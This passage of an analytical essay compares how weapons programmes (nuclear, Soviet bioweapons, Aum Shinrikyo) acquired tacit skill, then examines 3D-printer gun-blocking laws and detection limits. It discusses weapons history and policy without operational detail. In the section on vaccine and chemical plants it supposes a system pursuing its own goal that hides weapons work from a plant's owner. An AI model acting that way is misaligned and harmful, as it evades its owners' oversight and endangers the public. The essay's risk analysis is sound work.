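The factories also depended on unwritten knowledge, because written specifications never covered everything and production workers learned to fill the gaps. When a part had a slight scratch, plant staff often asked a designer whether it mattered. At Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, designers dealt with 150 to 200 such questions a month for each weapon system.

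A reactor engineer or astrophysicist could bring physics, mathematics and careful working habits to weapon design. But designers learned their judgement by comparing a weapon's predicted performance with test results, and no civilian job provided that feedback.

### Later programmes without experienced designers

If written knowledge were enough, later programmes should have gone faster than the first, especially those that set out to copy an existing bomb. The table uses MacKenzie and Spinardi's approximate dates. South Africa's date is for its first weapon, and the others are for a first test.

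| Country | Work began | First success | Years taken | Further years to a hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 8 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | 3 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 | none by 1995 |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | none by 1995 |

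The Soviet team had a detailed description of an American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, but the description did not give them the skill to build it. Yuli Khariton, the team's leader, asked for 70 people and had to explain why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that Soviet scientists had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. They also knew little about industrial production, so in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer joined the project to direct it.

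Britain also had the advantage of more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory. Its copy of the American bomb still took longer than the original and ended up with a different design, partly because of worries about safety. Each of the British scientists had seen only parts of the American work, so even together they lacked much of the practical knowledge. In 1944 Britain had planned an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people besides its industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons.

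The Soviet Union trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers, but the Chinese remembered the Soviet weapons designers sent to advise them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". American officials say that China later gave Pakistan a complete, tested design, and that Pakistan still needed several years to master part of it.

The dates are weaker evidence than they look because every country in the table except the United States had less money, industry or urgency than the first programme. All of them also had to produce *fissile material*, the uranium or plutonium in the bomb's core. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore decline to estimate how long the design work would take on its own.

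The Livermore case avoids some of these problems because the laboratory could use American material and had full access to the written knowledge at Los Alamos. It began work in 1952 with few people who had designed weapons before. Its first two tests failed, its third was a disappointment, and it had no success until March 1955. However, the laboratory had deliberately chosen unfamiliar designs, so inexperience was not the only reason for these results.

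MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the foreign programmes' first tests all seem to have succeeded, although most of these countries had no experienced designers. This doesn't fit their account well, and it suggests that capable scientists and engineers could learn enough of the missing skill within a few years, through experiments on the parts, to build a weapon that worked the first time. As Dennis concluded, missing know-how delayed these programmes but didn't stop them.

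The last column of the table also complicates the argument, because three of the four countries that followed the United States went from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi think tacit knowledge may matter less for that step. Another possible reason is that each country already had a weapons team, whose experience was much closer to the new task than any civilian engineer's. Later teams also knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible.

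### Reactors and equipment for sale

By the 1990s a new programme could buy much of what the first ones had to invent. Ordinary customers could buy computers as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s, along with commercial versions of some of the laboratories' software. Like PCR machines, these products replaced some of the skill their users would otherwise have needed.

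Iraq's nuclear weapons programme began in the mid-1970s with ample money and a fairly large technical workforce. It collected published research and bought specialised equipment from several Western countries, but had not produced a weapon when international inspectors examined it after the 1991 Gulf War. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite a judgement that the programme's main weakness was a lack of skilled people. The delay can't be attributed to a shortage of skill alone, because an Israeli air raid in 1981 had disabled a reactor that may have been the intended source of plutonium. But the weapon design was also unfinished, and the staff had to develop much of the necessary technique themselves.

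Civilian nuclear power can provide some of that technique. Reactor engineers learn to handle fissile materials and to predict how neutrons behave in them. MacKenzie and Spinardi expect this knowledge, both written and tacit, to help considerably in weapons work, which involves the same materials and many of the same methods but has a different goal and a partly different process. According to Dennis, India and Israel seem to have used knowledge from their civilian programmes in weapons work.

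According to Carrigan, countries that build nuclear weapons almost always rely on their own citizens, many of whom train abroad in peaceful nuclear work during the early years. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that unemployed weapons scientists would sell their expertise, and paid for programmes to keep them in peaceful work. The mass departure to hostile states never happened. Officials watching for scientists leaving Russia paid little attention to those who came there to train, and by 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites.

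Carrigan agrees that tacit knowledge matters but thinks that states can acquire much of it in civilian laboratories or by trial and error. She describes how engineers in Iran's uranium enrichment programme lost some machines before they traced the fault to a habit of the assembly workers. The problem probably delayed them by weeks, but they found the cause without a weapons designer's help. Dennis mentions a possible exception to her rule about foreigners. He concluded from a 2011 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency that Iran had brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist as an instructor.

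Her pattern shows that civilian training is common among countries that built weapons, but not that such training is enough. Iraq, which tried and failed to build a weapon, fits the pattern as well as South Africa, which succeeded. Judging how much the training contributes would also require counting the countries that sent scientists abroad and never built a weapon, whether or not they tried.

Every programme seems to have needed civilian skill, since none could have started without trained physicists, chemists and engineers. That skill must also have shortened the work, although nobody has measured by how much. Each new group of designers still had to develop its judgement about the weapon itself through its own experiments, because civilian skill did not include it.

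### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that nuclear weapons could be partly *uninvented*, contrary to common belief, because only the written knowledge of how to make them will always exist. If all design and production stopped for about two generations, the people with the tacit knowledge would die without having taught anyone. Their successors would have the documents but would have to reinvent much of the skill, and in a closely monitored world other countries might notice before they finished.

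Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back in the Bottle* quotes an analyst named Ford, who similarly argues that weapons design "can be terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence". Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats losing tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons programme, along with breaking up its institutions and supply of materials and changing how people think about the weapons.

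MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that nuclear weapons could be uninvented only in a qualified sense. Later scientists would know that a bomb can work and roughly which approaches had succeeded, which would save them from many dead ends. They could also learn relevant skills in nuclear power or conventional weapons work. An end to nuclear weapons would therefore last only if fissile material were controlled and governments no longer wanted the weapons.

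Skill can also decline while the weapons remain. The United States stopped testing for about three years from 1958. As senior staff left, their successors trusted the computer programs more. One interviewee told MacKenzie and Spinardi that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". When testing resumed, the tests showed that the programs had badly underestimated an effect of ageing, which cast doubt on many existing weapons. During the longer halt after the Cold War, laboratories tried to use simulation to train new scientists to maintain weapons they could not test (Gusterson 2005).

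Uninventing a weapon depends on skilled people forgetting and dying, so it would work less well if the skill were stored in a neural network. Somebody could save the network and load it decades later.

### How much judgement a crude weapon needs

Designers had a reason to emphasise judgement, because it helped them argue against a permanent ban on tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this problem themselves, but point out that the minority in the laboratories who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered. Nor did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

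The sociologist Benjamin Sims has replied to them with a different account, in which tacit knowledge is negotiated within a community. If he is right, an experienced designer's judgement depends partly on whom colleagues agree to trust, and a laboratory that stops testing may agree on new standards instead of simply losing the old skill. Spinardi comes close to this view in *Nuclear Weapons Experts* (1998), writing that the content and importance of such knowledge are always open to debate and that the disagreements line up with people's interests.

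Certification by an expert community matters a great deal when a government asks whether an untested weapon would work, because the answer depends on whose opinion the government accepts. A hostile group or machine that only wants a result wouldn't need that certification, though it would lose the colleagues who catch mistakes.

The main dispute about transfer is whether a crude weapon needs much special judgement. Most of the designers in the interviews had worked on sophisticated weapons, in which small errors could cause failure. One source quoted in the study says that the physics of simpler ones is "quite forgiving". Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American experiment in which Livermore asked three recently qualified physicists, who knew nothing about nuclear weapons, to produce a credible design from unclassified information. If three newcomers could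 do that, general training in physics prepares people for weapon design better than the designers' accounts suggest. But the experiment ended with a design on paper, and the Soviet and British teams had most of their trouble turning a design into a physical device.

In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued publicly that anyone who obtained the fissile material could build a crude weapon with ordinary equipment. Teller dismissed the idea. Taylor later put his name to a more cautious analysis, which held that a terrorist group would need experts in several fields, including people with practical experience of the particular techniques. MacKenzie and Spinardi prefer the later account but say they can't rule out the earlier one, since nobody is known to have tried. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they add that South Africa's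 programme took some short cuts, though American intelligence could follow it in reasonable detail.

The skill needed for a hostile goal therefore depends partly on how reliable the result has to be. Someone who would accept a weapon that might fail would need less judgement than a national laboratory, and civilian training would cover more of the work. Fissile material would still be an obstacle. Almost every country with nuclear weapons has had to produce its own, which has usually cost far more than designing the weapon. At the peak of construction, 45,000 people were working at the Hanford site in Washington State to build the reactors for the first American plutonium.

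## Civilian biologists and chemists in weapons programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, thinks many politicians and analysts overlook how hard it is to acquire the skill to make biological weapons. They have concluded that the weapons must be cheap and easy to make because they need no fissile material. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that problems of skill and organisation constrain small programmes in the same way as large ones, and that secret programmes suffer more because secrecy stops knowledge from spreading. She expanded the article into a 2014 book of the same name, using interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) discuss the book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, and Ouagrham-Gormley replies.

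She argues that written instructions leave out more for living organisms, which evolve and react to small differences in handling, than for uranium and plutonium, which have predictable physical properties. Laboratory workers also tend to modify a standard procedure until it works, and they rarely record the changes.

The Soviet programme and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo both drew on people who had trained for legitimate work, but with very different resources.

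### Recruits for the Soviet programme

The Soviet army opened its first biological weapons laboratories in 1928. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and a year later it created Biopreparat to continue the work under civilian cover. Officially Biopreparat belonged to the microbiological industry, but the defence ministry funded it and a lieutenant general headed it. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) counts about 40 research and production sites, while *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts 47 for the whole nonmilitary side of the programme.

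Military scientists carried out much of the Soviet programme's offensive research, according to Pandora Report's *Book Review / The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). But the programme's civilian cover let it recruit scientists from ordinary research. One of Biopreparat's founders, for example, had previously run two public-health institutes that monitored infectious disease. Soviet research institutes also commonly sought contracts from well-funded military organisations, so some academic biologists may have contributed without changing jobs.

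The best-documented site is at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where construction began in 1982 behind an ordinary biotechnology factory called Progress. A former deputy director of Progress led the new plant during construction, and Progress supplied it with specialists, power and heat. The plant also invited leading biotechnologists and promising young scientists from Russia, and sent new staff on special courses at research institutes. It employed 350 people in 1984 and about 800 by 1991.

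Some skill also passed from weapons work back to civilian work. Bozheyeva and colleagues report that Progress adopted an improved process for making ethanol that the weapons plant had developed. The two sites evidently had much technical work in common, although their goals were different.

The plant also took in specialists from military facilities. In 1979 an accident at a military site in Sverdlovsk killed about 70 people and forced the site to cut back its work. Its core specialists moved to Stepnogorsk with their equipment between 1984 and 1987, and others came from a military institute in Kirov. The combined team reached its main research goal in 1988.

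Kathleen Vogel, who examined the former Soviet weapons plant at Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, concludes in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* that the essential skills lay in the staff's accumulated experience and that money, recipes and equipment could not replace them. The plant's recruitment fits this conclusion, because its managers had qualified biotechnologists and modern equipment but still brought in people who had done the work before. This doesn't show how long the civilians would have needed without those experienced recruits.

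### Secrecy, fear and moves between sites

Transferring work between sites, teams and individuals caused long delays and repeated failures in both the Soviet and American programmes. Ouagrham-Gormley's book describes tacit knowledge as "local, person specific, private, and noncumulative". Moving experienced people helps, but part of what they know is which colleague can solve which problem, and that knowledge becomes useless if the team breaks up.

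Soviet secrecy made such losses worse. According to the Arms Control Association's *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015), a review of the book, many institutes did not let their scientists share tacit knowledge with colleagues at other institutes or their own. Officials made exceptions for small groups when a project needed specialised help. KGB agents in the laboratories reported on progress, and some scientists faked results to avoid being punished for a lack of it. Others followed orders they knew were technically impossible.

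A few directors protected their staff from this. One told Ouagrham-Gormley that he had kept political pressure away from the research and encouraged his scientists to solve problems together and communicate with colleagues abroad. But the programme was so fragmented that what the better institutes learned did not reach the others.

By the 1960s the Soviet programme had achieved about as much as the American one, despite starting 20 years earlier. It expanded enormously after 1972 but, according to Ouagrham-Gormley's reply, never produced the new kinds of weapon it pursued. The American programme allowed much freer exchange between scientists, including those in universities and companies. But it had weak coordination and wavering political support, and after almost three decades it had no weapon that suited the armed forces.

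Unlike the sapphire and laser cases, these histories show that an organisation can have a skill and still fail because the person who has it never meets the person who needs it. Robots running copies of the same network would largely avoid this problem, but false records would still affect them. If an institute's staff fabricated results out of fear, a network trained on their logbooks would learn from those results too.

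### Turning the sites to civilian work

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Moscow stopped paying for its weapons sites in Kazakhstan, and Kazakhstan's new government tried to convert them to peaceful use. This is transfer in the opposite direction, from weapons to ordinary products. Bozheyeva and colleagues compare three sites as they were in the late 1990s.

| | Stepnogorsk plant | Agricultural institute | Anti-Plague Institute |
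|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet role | Developing and producing weapons | Research on diseases of crops and livestock, partly for weapons | Mainly public health, with some defensive military work |
| Specialists or staff who stayed | About 200 of 700 biotechnologists | At least half of the staff | At least half of the staff |
| Later work | Syringes, tablets, probiotics and laboratory supplies | Veterinary vaccines and diagnostic tests | Vaccines, diagnostic tests and disease monitoring |

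The Stepnogorsk plant had planned to make insulin and antibiotics. By 1998 it had split into seven small businesses with 113 employees in total. One of their main products was disposable syringes, which require hardly any of the staff's biological skill to make.

The plant's failure is only weak evidence that the skill did not transfer, because many other problems could explain it. The buildings were expensive to run and did not meet the quality standards for medicines. The managers had never had to sell anything, and foreign companies were already entering the market. A joint venture with an American firm, with $5.8 million in funding, collapsed after the plant failed to pay its utility bills and its utilities were cut off. The partners had also signed contracts before properly checking each other.

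The agricultural institute had much less military equipment to replace, and its new products were close to its old research. It started unsuccessfully under the agriculture ministry but later had a plant that could meet all of Kazakhstan's demand for veterinary vaccines. The Anti-Plague Institute hardly needed converting, since most of its equipment had always suited civilian work.

The difference between the sites seems to have depended more on process than on biology. A scientist who knew how to develop a vaccine could continue doing so for a new customer, but the staff of a huge plant run without regard to cost had to learn a different business. At a former Biopreparat institute near Moscow, lack of money had kept specialists' skills out of use, which supports this reading. Many of those who had left came back when international grants raised salaries to between $400 and $600 a month,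 at a time when Russian scientists typically earned no more than $50.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic sect, attacked the Tokyo underground with a nerve agent on 20 March 1995. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The sect had also tried and failed to make biological weapons.

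Much of what outsiders know about both efforts comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman, Leighton and others, 2011), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. A second edition (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) added analysis. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the team interviewed key Aum members at length, including some on death row.

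Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the study, attributed the difference between the two efforts to skill. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that biology requires "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas with chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe".

His condition about training matters because the sect's leading chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree in organic chemistry and so had already spent years carrying out written procedures and correcting them when they went wrong. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had been a graduate student in virology. Working with bacteria requires different laboratory practice from working with viruses, so his training was less relevant to the bacterial work than his position suggested. Alex Spelling, reviewing Ouagrham-Gormley's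 book in the roundtable, draws the same lesson from it, that scientists cannot easily carry their expertise from one branch of biology to another.

Poor organisation also hindered Aum. Ouagrham-Gormley found that the sect lost tacit knowledge when it moved its biological operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security. She lists faults it shared with the Iraqi and South African programmes, such as choosing people for loyalty and making decisions out of fear. Yet she considers Aum better placed than most terrorist groups because, much like a state, it had plenty of resources and a stable base.

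The same leaders ran both efforts with the same need for secrecy, so bad management can't easily explain why the chemical effort got further. The comparison supports Danzig's explanation, but it involves only one organisation and a handful of scientists, and a more suitable biologist might have changed the outcome. The gap between the two fields may also have narrowed since the 1990s. According to the Arms Control Association's review, chemistry and biology increasingly share tools and methods.

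Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the sect. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to suspect that American warnings about how easy biological weapons were to make were disinformation meant to make terrorists waste their time.

### Whether the barriers are overstated

Some critics accept Ouagrham-Gormley's history but question how much it shows about skill. In the roundtable, the political scientist Jacques Hymans asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything if it was as badly organised as she describes. He suggests that its size and fragmentation may even have helped, by giving scientists some protection from Moscow. Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, points out that such a badly run programme is a poor test of whether newer biological methods could produce new weapons, since its failures might have had more to do with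 the Soviet Union than with the methods.

Ouagrham-Gormley replies that Soviet scientists had little autonomy and that the successes came from directors who worked around the system. She adds that freedom was not enough in South Africa, where the programme's head faced no political or military interference and used the resources for his own profit. In her account, management and skill are compatible explanations, because management determines whether people stay together long enough to develop a skill and pass it on.

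This account of how programmes fail is persuasive, but it makes the size of the skill barrier hard to estimate. None of the five programmes in her book combined good management with steady support, so there is no comparison case to show how much of the delay would remain if management improved.

The verdict also depends on what counts as success. Ouagrham-Gormley counts a programme as successful only if it produces a working weapon that can cause mass casualties, so she regards South Africa's as a failure. Hymans objects that it did its assigned job of equipping assassins. He also notes that the Sverdlovsk accident could have killed many more people than it did, even though it involved a product that the Soviet programme had not finished developing. Someone with lower standards than an army might need less skill, as with crude nuclear weapons.

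Vogel's *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* describes a common view that automation and the worldwide spread of equipment are *deskilling* biology, so people with little training will be able to do what once took experts. Vogel calls this the "biotech revolution" model. She prefers an "evolution" model, based on studies of commercial biotechnology in which successful innovations typically took about 35 years to become useful.

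Vogel's evidence includes a 2002 experiment that other researchers failed to repeat, even with the written procedure and free access to the materials, because they had not learned to judge by eye when one preparation was ready. In her lecture *A New Framework for Assessing Bioweapons Threats* (2013), on the case studies in her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, Vogel argues that American assessments since the 1990s have had blind spots about such social and practical factors.

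Her examples show that deskilling was incomplete in 2013, but not that it had stopped. Some techniques, such as PCR, had already come to require less skill. Each model may be right about different techniques, but a weapons programme would still need all of its techniques to work together.

AI advice could also lower the barrier because a language model, unlike a journal article, can answer follow-up questions at any hour. It might therefore replace some of the direct contact through which people pass on relational tacit knowledge. It is less able to help with skills that, according to Ouagrham-Gormley, pass only through long collaboration, or with cues that the user doesn't know how to notice or report. The Massachusetts trial was too small to show how much such advice helps novices. Advice also does little for an organisation whose staff are afraid to admit mistakes, though machines that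 did the work themselves might not need human staff.

### Experience in vaccine, fermentation and chemical plants

A machine that had worked in a vaccine or fermentation plant would start in roughly the same position as Stepnogorsk's civilian recruits. It would be able to keep equipment clean and cultures healthy, and perhaps to recognise a failing batch. The exchange of people and methods between Progress and the weapons plant suggests that much of this skill would still be useful if the goal changed.

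The machine would lack whatever Stepnogorsk had to get from special courses and the Sverdlovsk specialists, because an ordinary vaccine plant has no reason to teach it. MacKenzie and Spinardi's weapons designers similarly relied on judgement they could learn only from weapons work. Nobody has measured how much the machine would be missing. General experience in biology would not be a good guide to its abilities either, since Endo was an experienced biologist but seems to have had the wrong kind of experience.

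Danzig's explanation suggests that chemical experience would carry over more easily, but he was talking about trained chemists, who have followed many different procedures and know what to do when one fails. A robot that changes filters and reads gauges in a plant with a single product has had very little practice at either. The variety of its work would matter more than how many years it had spent around chemicals, as it did in the experiments with π0.7.

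The Soviet programme's slow progress is a poor guide to how quickly robots would progress, because it was partly due to the scientists' fear of the KGB, which robots would not have. Copying the robots' neural network to a new site would also avoid some of the losses Aum suffered when it moved to Mount Fuji.

Secrecy would still hinder the work if machines did it. Someone who misuses a plant's robots, or a system that pursues its own goal there, has to hide the work from the owner. This limits the material available and the number of attempts that can fail before somebody asks questions. It also makes it harder to consult experts or send samples to an outside laboratory, which the novices in Massachusetts could do.

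## Laws to stop 3D printers making gun parts

In 2026, lawmakers in New York, Washington State and California tried to require 3D printers to recognise gun parts and refuse to make them. If a plant's machines could refuse forbidden products in the same way, anyone misusing them would find it harder to hide the work from the owner.

A 3D printer builds an object from a digital design, usually by laying down thin layers of plastic. According to ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026), an Associated Press story, the number of printers worldwide has grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million, and some cost only a few hundred dollars. People use them to make toys, prosthetic limbs and aeroplane parts, and also gun parts from designs found online. The resulting guns have no serial numbers, so police struggle to trace them.

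A printer makes the same kinds of movement whether it is printing a bracket or part of a gun, so its ability carries over almost completely to the forbidden use. Printers are therefore a good test of the argument's fourth premise, that nothing else stops the use.

### Two laws and a failed bill

New York acted first, with a bill that became law on 27 May 2026 (LegiScan's *NY S09005*, 2026). The bill, New York State Legislature's *S. 9005--C A. 10005--C* (2026), forbids anyone to sell or deliver a 3D printer in the state unless it has *blocking technology*. This technology stops a job from starting until software has checked the file and determined that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part.

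The ban has not started. The state first has to convene a working group of experts, which has a year to recommend standards. Officials then have nine months to write rules, and the ban begins a year after they publish them. If everyone takes the full time allowed, the ban will begin in about May 2029. But if the working group reports that blocking isn't technologically feasible, the state doesn't have to write rules until the group finds that it is.

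California's Assembly Bill 2047 became law on 26 September 2026, and it depends even more on technology that does not yet exist in an agreed form. According to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), the state's Department of Justice must start checking by July 2027 whether ASTM International, a private standards body, has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has 24 months to issue its own requirements. The sales ban follows a year later. If the department starts checking in July 2027 and uses all 24 months, the ban would start between mid-2030 and mid-2032, depending on when ASTM publishes. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop looking, and the ban may never start.

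Earlier versions of the bill were much stricter. *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026) lists some of what legislators removed, including civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and a requirement that manufacturers attest that each model complied. They also dropped a clause that made it a crime to disable the block in order to make guns.

Washington's proposal would have taken effect soonest and carried the heaviest penalties. *House Bill 2321* (Washington State Legislature, 2026) would have required every printer sold after 1 July 2027 to have a block that worked "with a high degree of reliability" and that even a technically skilled user could not defeat. Manufacturers would have had to swear that their printers complied. BillTrack50 (2026) lists the bill as having died on 12 March 2026.

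| | New York | Washington | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who sells or delivers a printer | Makers, wholesalers and sellers | Makers and anyone who sells a printer |
| Machines covered | Printers and computer-controlled cutting machines | Printers and computer-controlled cutting machines | Machines that build in layers from resin or similar material |
| Penalties | Court orders, repayment and private lawsuits; $5,000 per item for gun businesses | Up to five years in prison and a $15,000 fine; perjury charges for false statements | None in the act itself |
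| Exemptions | Licensed gunsmiths, with the attorney general's approval | Printers made and sold only for licensed gun makers | Printers used only for entertainment props |
| Status | Law, but sales ban not yet in force | Dead | Law, but sales ban not yet in force |

New York's $5,000 penalty applies to businesses that deal in guns, ammunition, gun parts or gun-design files, and it applies per gun, part or file rather than per printer. It therefore doesn't seem to cover a shop that sells only printers, although the act's other remedies do.

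Some states have instead made the offence depend on what a person does or intends, which doesn't require a printer to recognise gun parts. Colorado passed a law against knowingly printing potentially functional guns or components, as Thubron reports in *California passes bill requiring gun-blocking software in 3D printers*. Washington's legislature passed a bill aimed at intent while the printer bill stalled, according to Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls*.

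### What a printer can examine

A print job starts as a design file that describes the surface of an object. A program called a *slicer* divides the object into layers and converts them into instructions that tell the printer where to move and how much plastic to release. The printer's built-in software, or *firmware*, then carries out the instructions. A check could examine the design file, the instructions or, with a camera, the object as it is printed. All three states wanted a decision before printing starts, so none required a camera.

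Washington's bill described several places to put the check. In one arrangement, the firmware examines the machine instructions for every job before printing, but it has to work out the shape from a long list of movements. In the others, the slicer examines the design, where the shape is easier to identify, and the printer accepts instructions only from slicers that perform the check, so the owner can't freely choose which software to use.

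The check needs a way to recognise gun parts, wherever it runs. TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* describes two common proposals. One compares each file with a database of known gun designs, and the other uses software trained to assess the object's shape. New York's act allows officials to build a library of gun designs for these checks, including scans of guns that police have seized. Because the library would put many designs in one place, the act also requires safeguards against misuse. Washington's bill would have required the software to look for modified versions of known files as well as exact copies.

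Solomon Diamond, an engineer at Dartmouth College, compares the idea to a phone app that identifies a tree from a photograph. Physna, a company that sells shape-matching software, told the Associated Press that the technology is mature and "ready to be applied to this problem". However, Physna would profit from these laws, and searching for similar shapes is easier than working out what a shape is for.

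### Why a shape doesn't reveal its purpose

Many gun parts look like parts of other things. TechRadar mentions that software might mistake tubes, brackets and levers for gun parts. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, gives the example of a model of a hand drill, which somewhat resembles a gun.

The printer may also make only some of a gun's parts. Hackaday's *Washington State Bill Seeks to Add Firearms Detection to 3D Printers* (2026) notes that people build guns at home from spare parts, kits and home-made components, and that the most important parts, such as the barrel, have to be metal or something similar. Software that examines one print job can check only that component, without the others that would make its purpose obvious. New York and Washington addressed part of this problem by covering cutting machines and forbidding certain parts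 as well as whole guns.

The exemptions show that whether a print is permitted depends on who is making it and why, and the file doesn't contain that information. A licensed gunsmith in New York can get permission to buy a printer with no block and print a file that a printer with the block would have to reject. A film company in California may want a prop that looks as much like a gun as possible.

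Rarity makes errors more troublesome. Let b be the share of all print jobs that are gun parts, t the share of those that the software catches, and f the share of innocent jobs that it blocks by mistake. The share of blocked jobs that really are gun parts is

bt / (bt + (1 − b)f).

Suppose, for illustration, that one job in 10,000 is a gun part, and that the software catches 95% of gun parts and wrongly blocks 1% of other jobs. Fewer than one in 100 blocked jobs would then be a gun part. For half of the blocked jobs to be gun parts, the software could wrongly block only about one in 10,500 other jobs. That is a demanding standard for software that has to tell a gun part from a bracket. A less strict setting would wrongly block fewer jobs but let more gun parts through.

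### Evidence and objections

Supporters have good evidence that the problem is growing. Everytown for Gun Safety, a campaign group, reports that police in 20 cities recovered nearly 1,000% more 3D-printed guns over five years. We can't tell from the percentage alone how many guns that was, and a rise from a small number can look dramatic. According to ABC News, police reported about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes to the federal government in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, but the federal report doesn't give the number that were 3D-printed.

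Everytown's *Leading the Way* also describes cases such as an 18-year-old in San Jose who had two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns in his bedroom. The bill's supporters included California's police chiefs, its medical association and several cities. All of this concerns the need for some response, but doesn't show that blocking would work. Neither state's ban is in force, so there are no results from either.

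Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, says the association supports the New York and California legislation but that "it's not going to work", because criminals will still find ways to make guns. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, calls print blocking unfeasible and says it would harm competition, free expression and privacy. The privacy worry is that printers would send people's designs to a company's servers for inspection, which would be a serious problem for manufacturers that have to keep sensitive designs offline.

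According to Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*, EFF also argued that California's clause against disabling the block would effectively have criminalised independent open-source firmware. Legislators removed the clause, which resolves that objection. They have not decided who would see the files, because nobody has written the technical standard.

A reasonable reply to Decker is that a block doesn't have to stop everybody. Washington's bill stated that the software did not need "a perfect success rate", and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's bill, presents blocking as an "upstream" measure that would act before a gun exists. If many of the people who print guns download a popular design and print it unchanged, matching known files could stop a good number of them. Nobody seems to have measured how many print guns that way. The effect would also be gradual,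 because California's law doesn't apply to existing printers.

EFF made the strongest opposing claim in June, when it said that "there is no world where the mandated technology actually works as intended". This seems about right if the aim is to stop determined users, but too strong if the aim is to stop some casual ones. Legislators partly conceded the point in both enacted laws by making the ban conditional on feasibility.

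Gun parts may be easier to recognize after they have been printed. Researchers at Curtin University in Australia matched 26 of 28 printed samples to the plastic product they came from, according to Tom's Hardware's *3D-printed ghost guns may now have a way to be traced*. The method works on only one common plastic so far, and the team used a single printer. It can't prevent someone from making a gun, but it doesn't require guessing what a shape is for, because police already have the gun.

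### The mark on a banknote

Photocopiers are an older and more successful example of machines that block forbidden jobs. Many banknotes carry a pattern of small rings, often called the EURion constellation, and many colour copiers won't copy a page if they detect it. The copier checks for this one fixed mark without assessing whether the page looks like money or what the user wants it for. The issuer put the mark there so that machines could find it.

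Three features of banknotes make this possible. A central bank controls the design of every genuine note, so it can put the mark on all of them. A forger wants a copy that looks like the original, including the mark. Hardly any other documents carry the mark, so the copier rarely refuses a legitimate job. This means f in the formula above is close to zero, so most refusals are correct even though very few people try to copy money.

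Home-made guns have none of these features. No single issuer controls the designs, and a gun only has to fire, whatever it looks like. A legislature also cannot add a mark to a shape that anyone can draw.

Another part of New York's act shows that some weapons do have a recognisable sign. It bans dealers from selling pistols that are easy to convert to automatic fire, defines them partly by one internal component, and requires the state police to publish a list of models. Gun-rights groups sued over this ban in August 2026, according to WXXI News' *Gun groups sue over NY law* (2026). They argue that the pistols aren't relevantly different from others and that the ban is unconstitutional. A recognisable sign makes a rule easier to apply but doesn't settle whether it is justified.

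### Which physical harms have a sign

Blocking is easier when the forbidden output has a stable sign that harmless outputs lack. Forged passports and other official documents can have one if the issuer adds it to the originals. Fissile material has a natural one because it gives off detectable radiation. This is partly why controls on nuclear weapons concentrate on the material.

DNA made to order is an intermediate case. Many companies that synthesise it compare orders with the sequences of known dangerous organisms. A DNA sequence is a better sign of danger than the shape of a bracket, because what DNA does depends closely on its sequence. But a list of known dangers can't cover every unknown one, and many harmless organisms share sequences with harmful ones.

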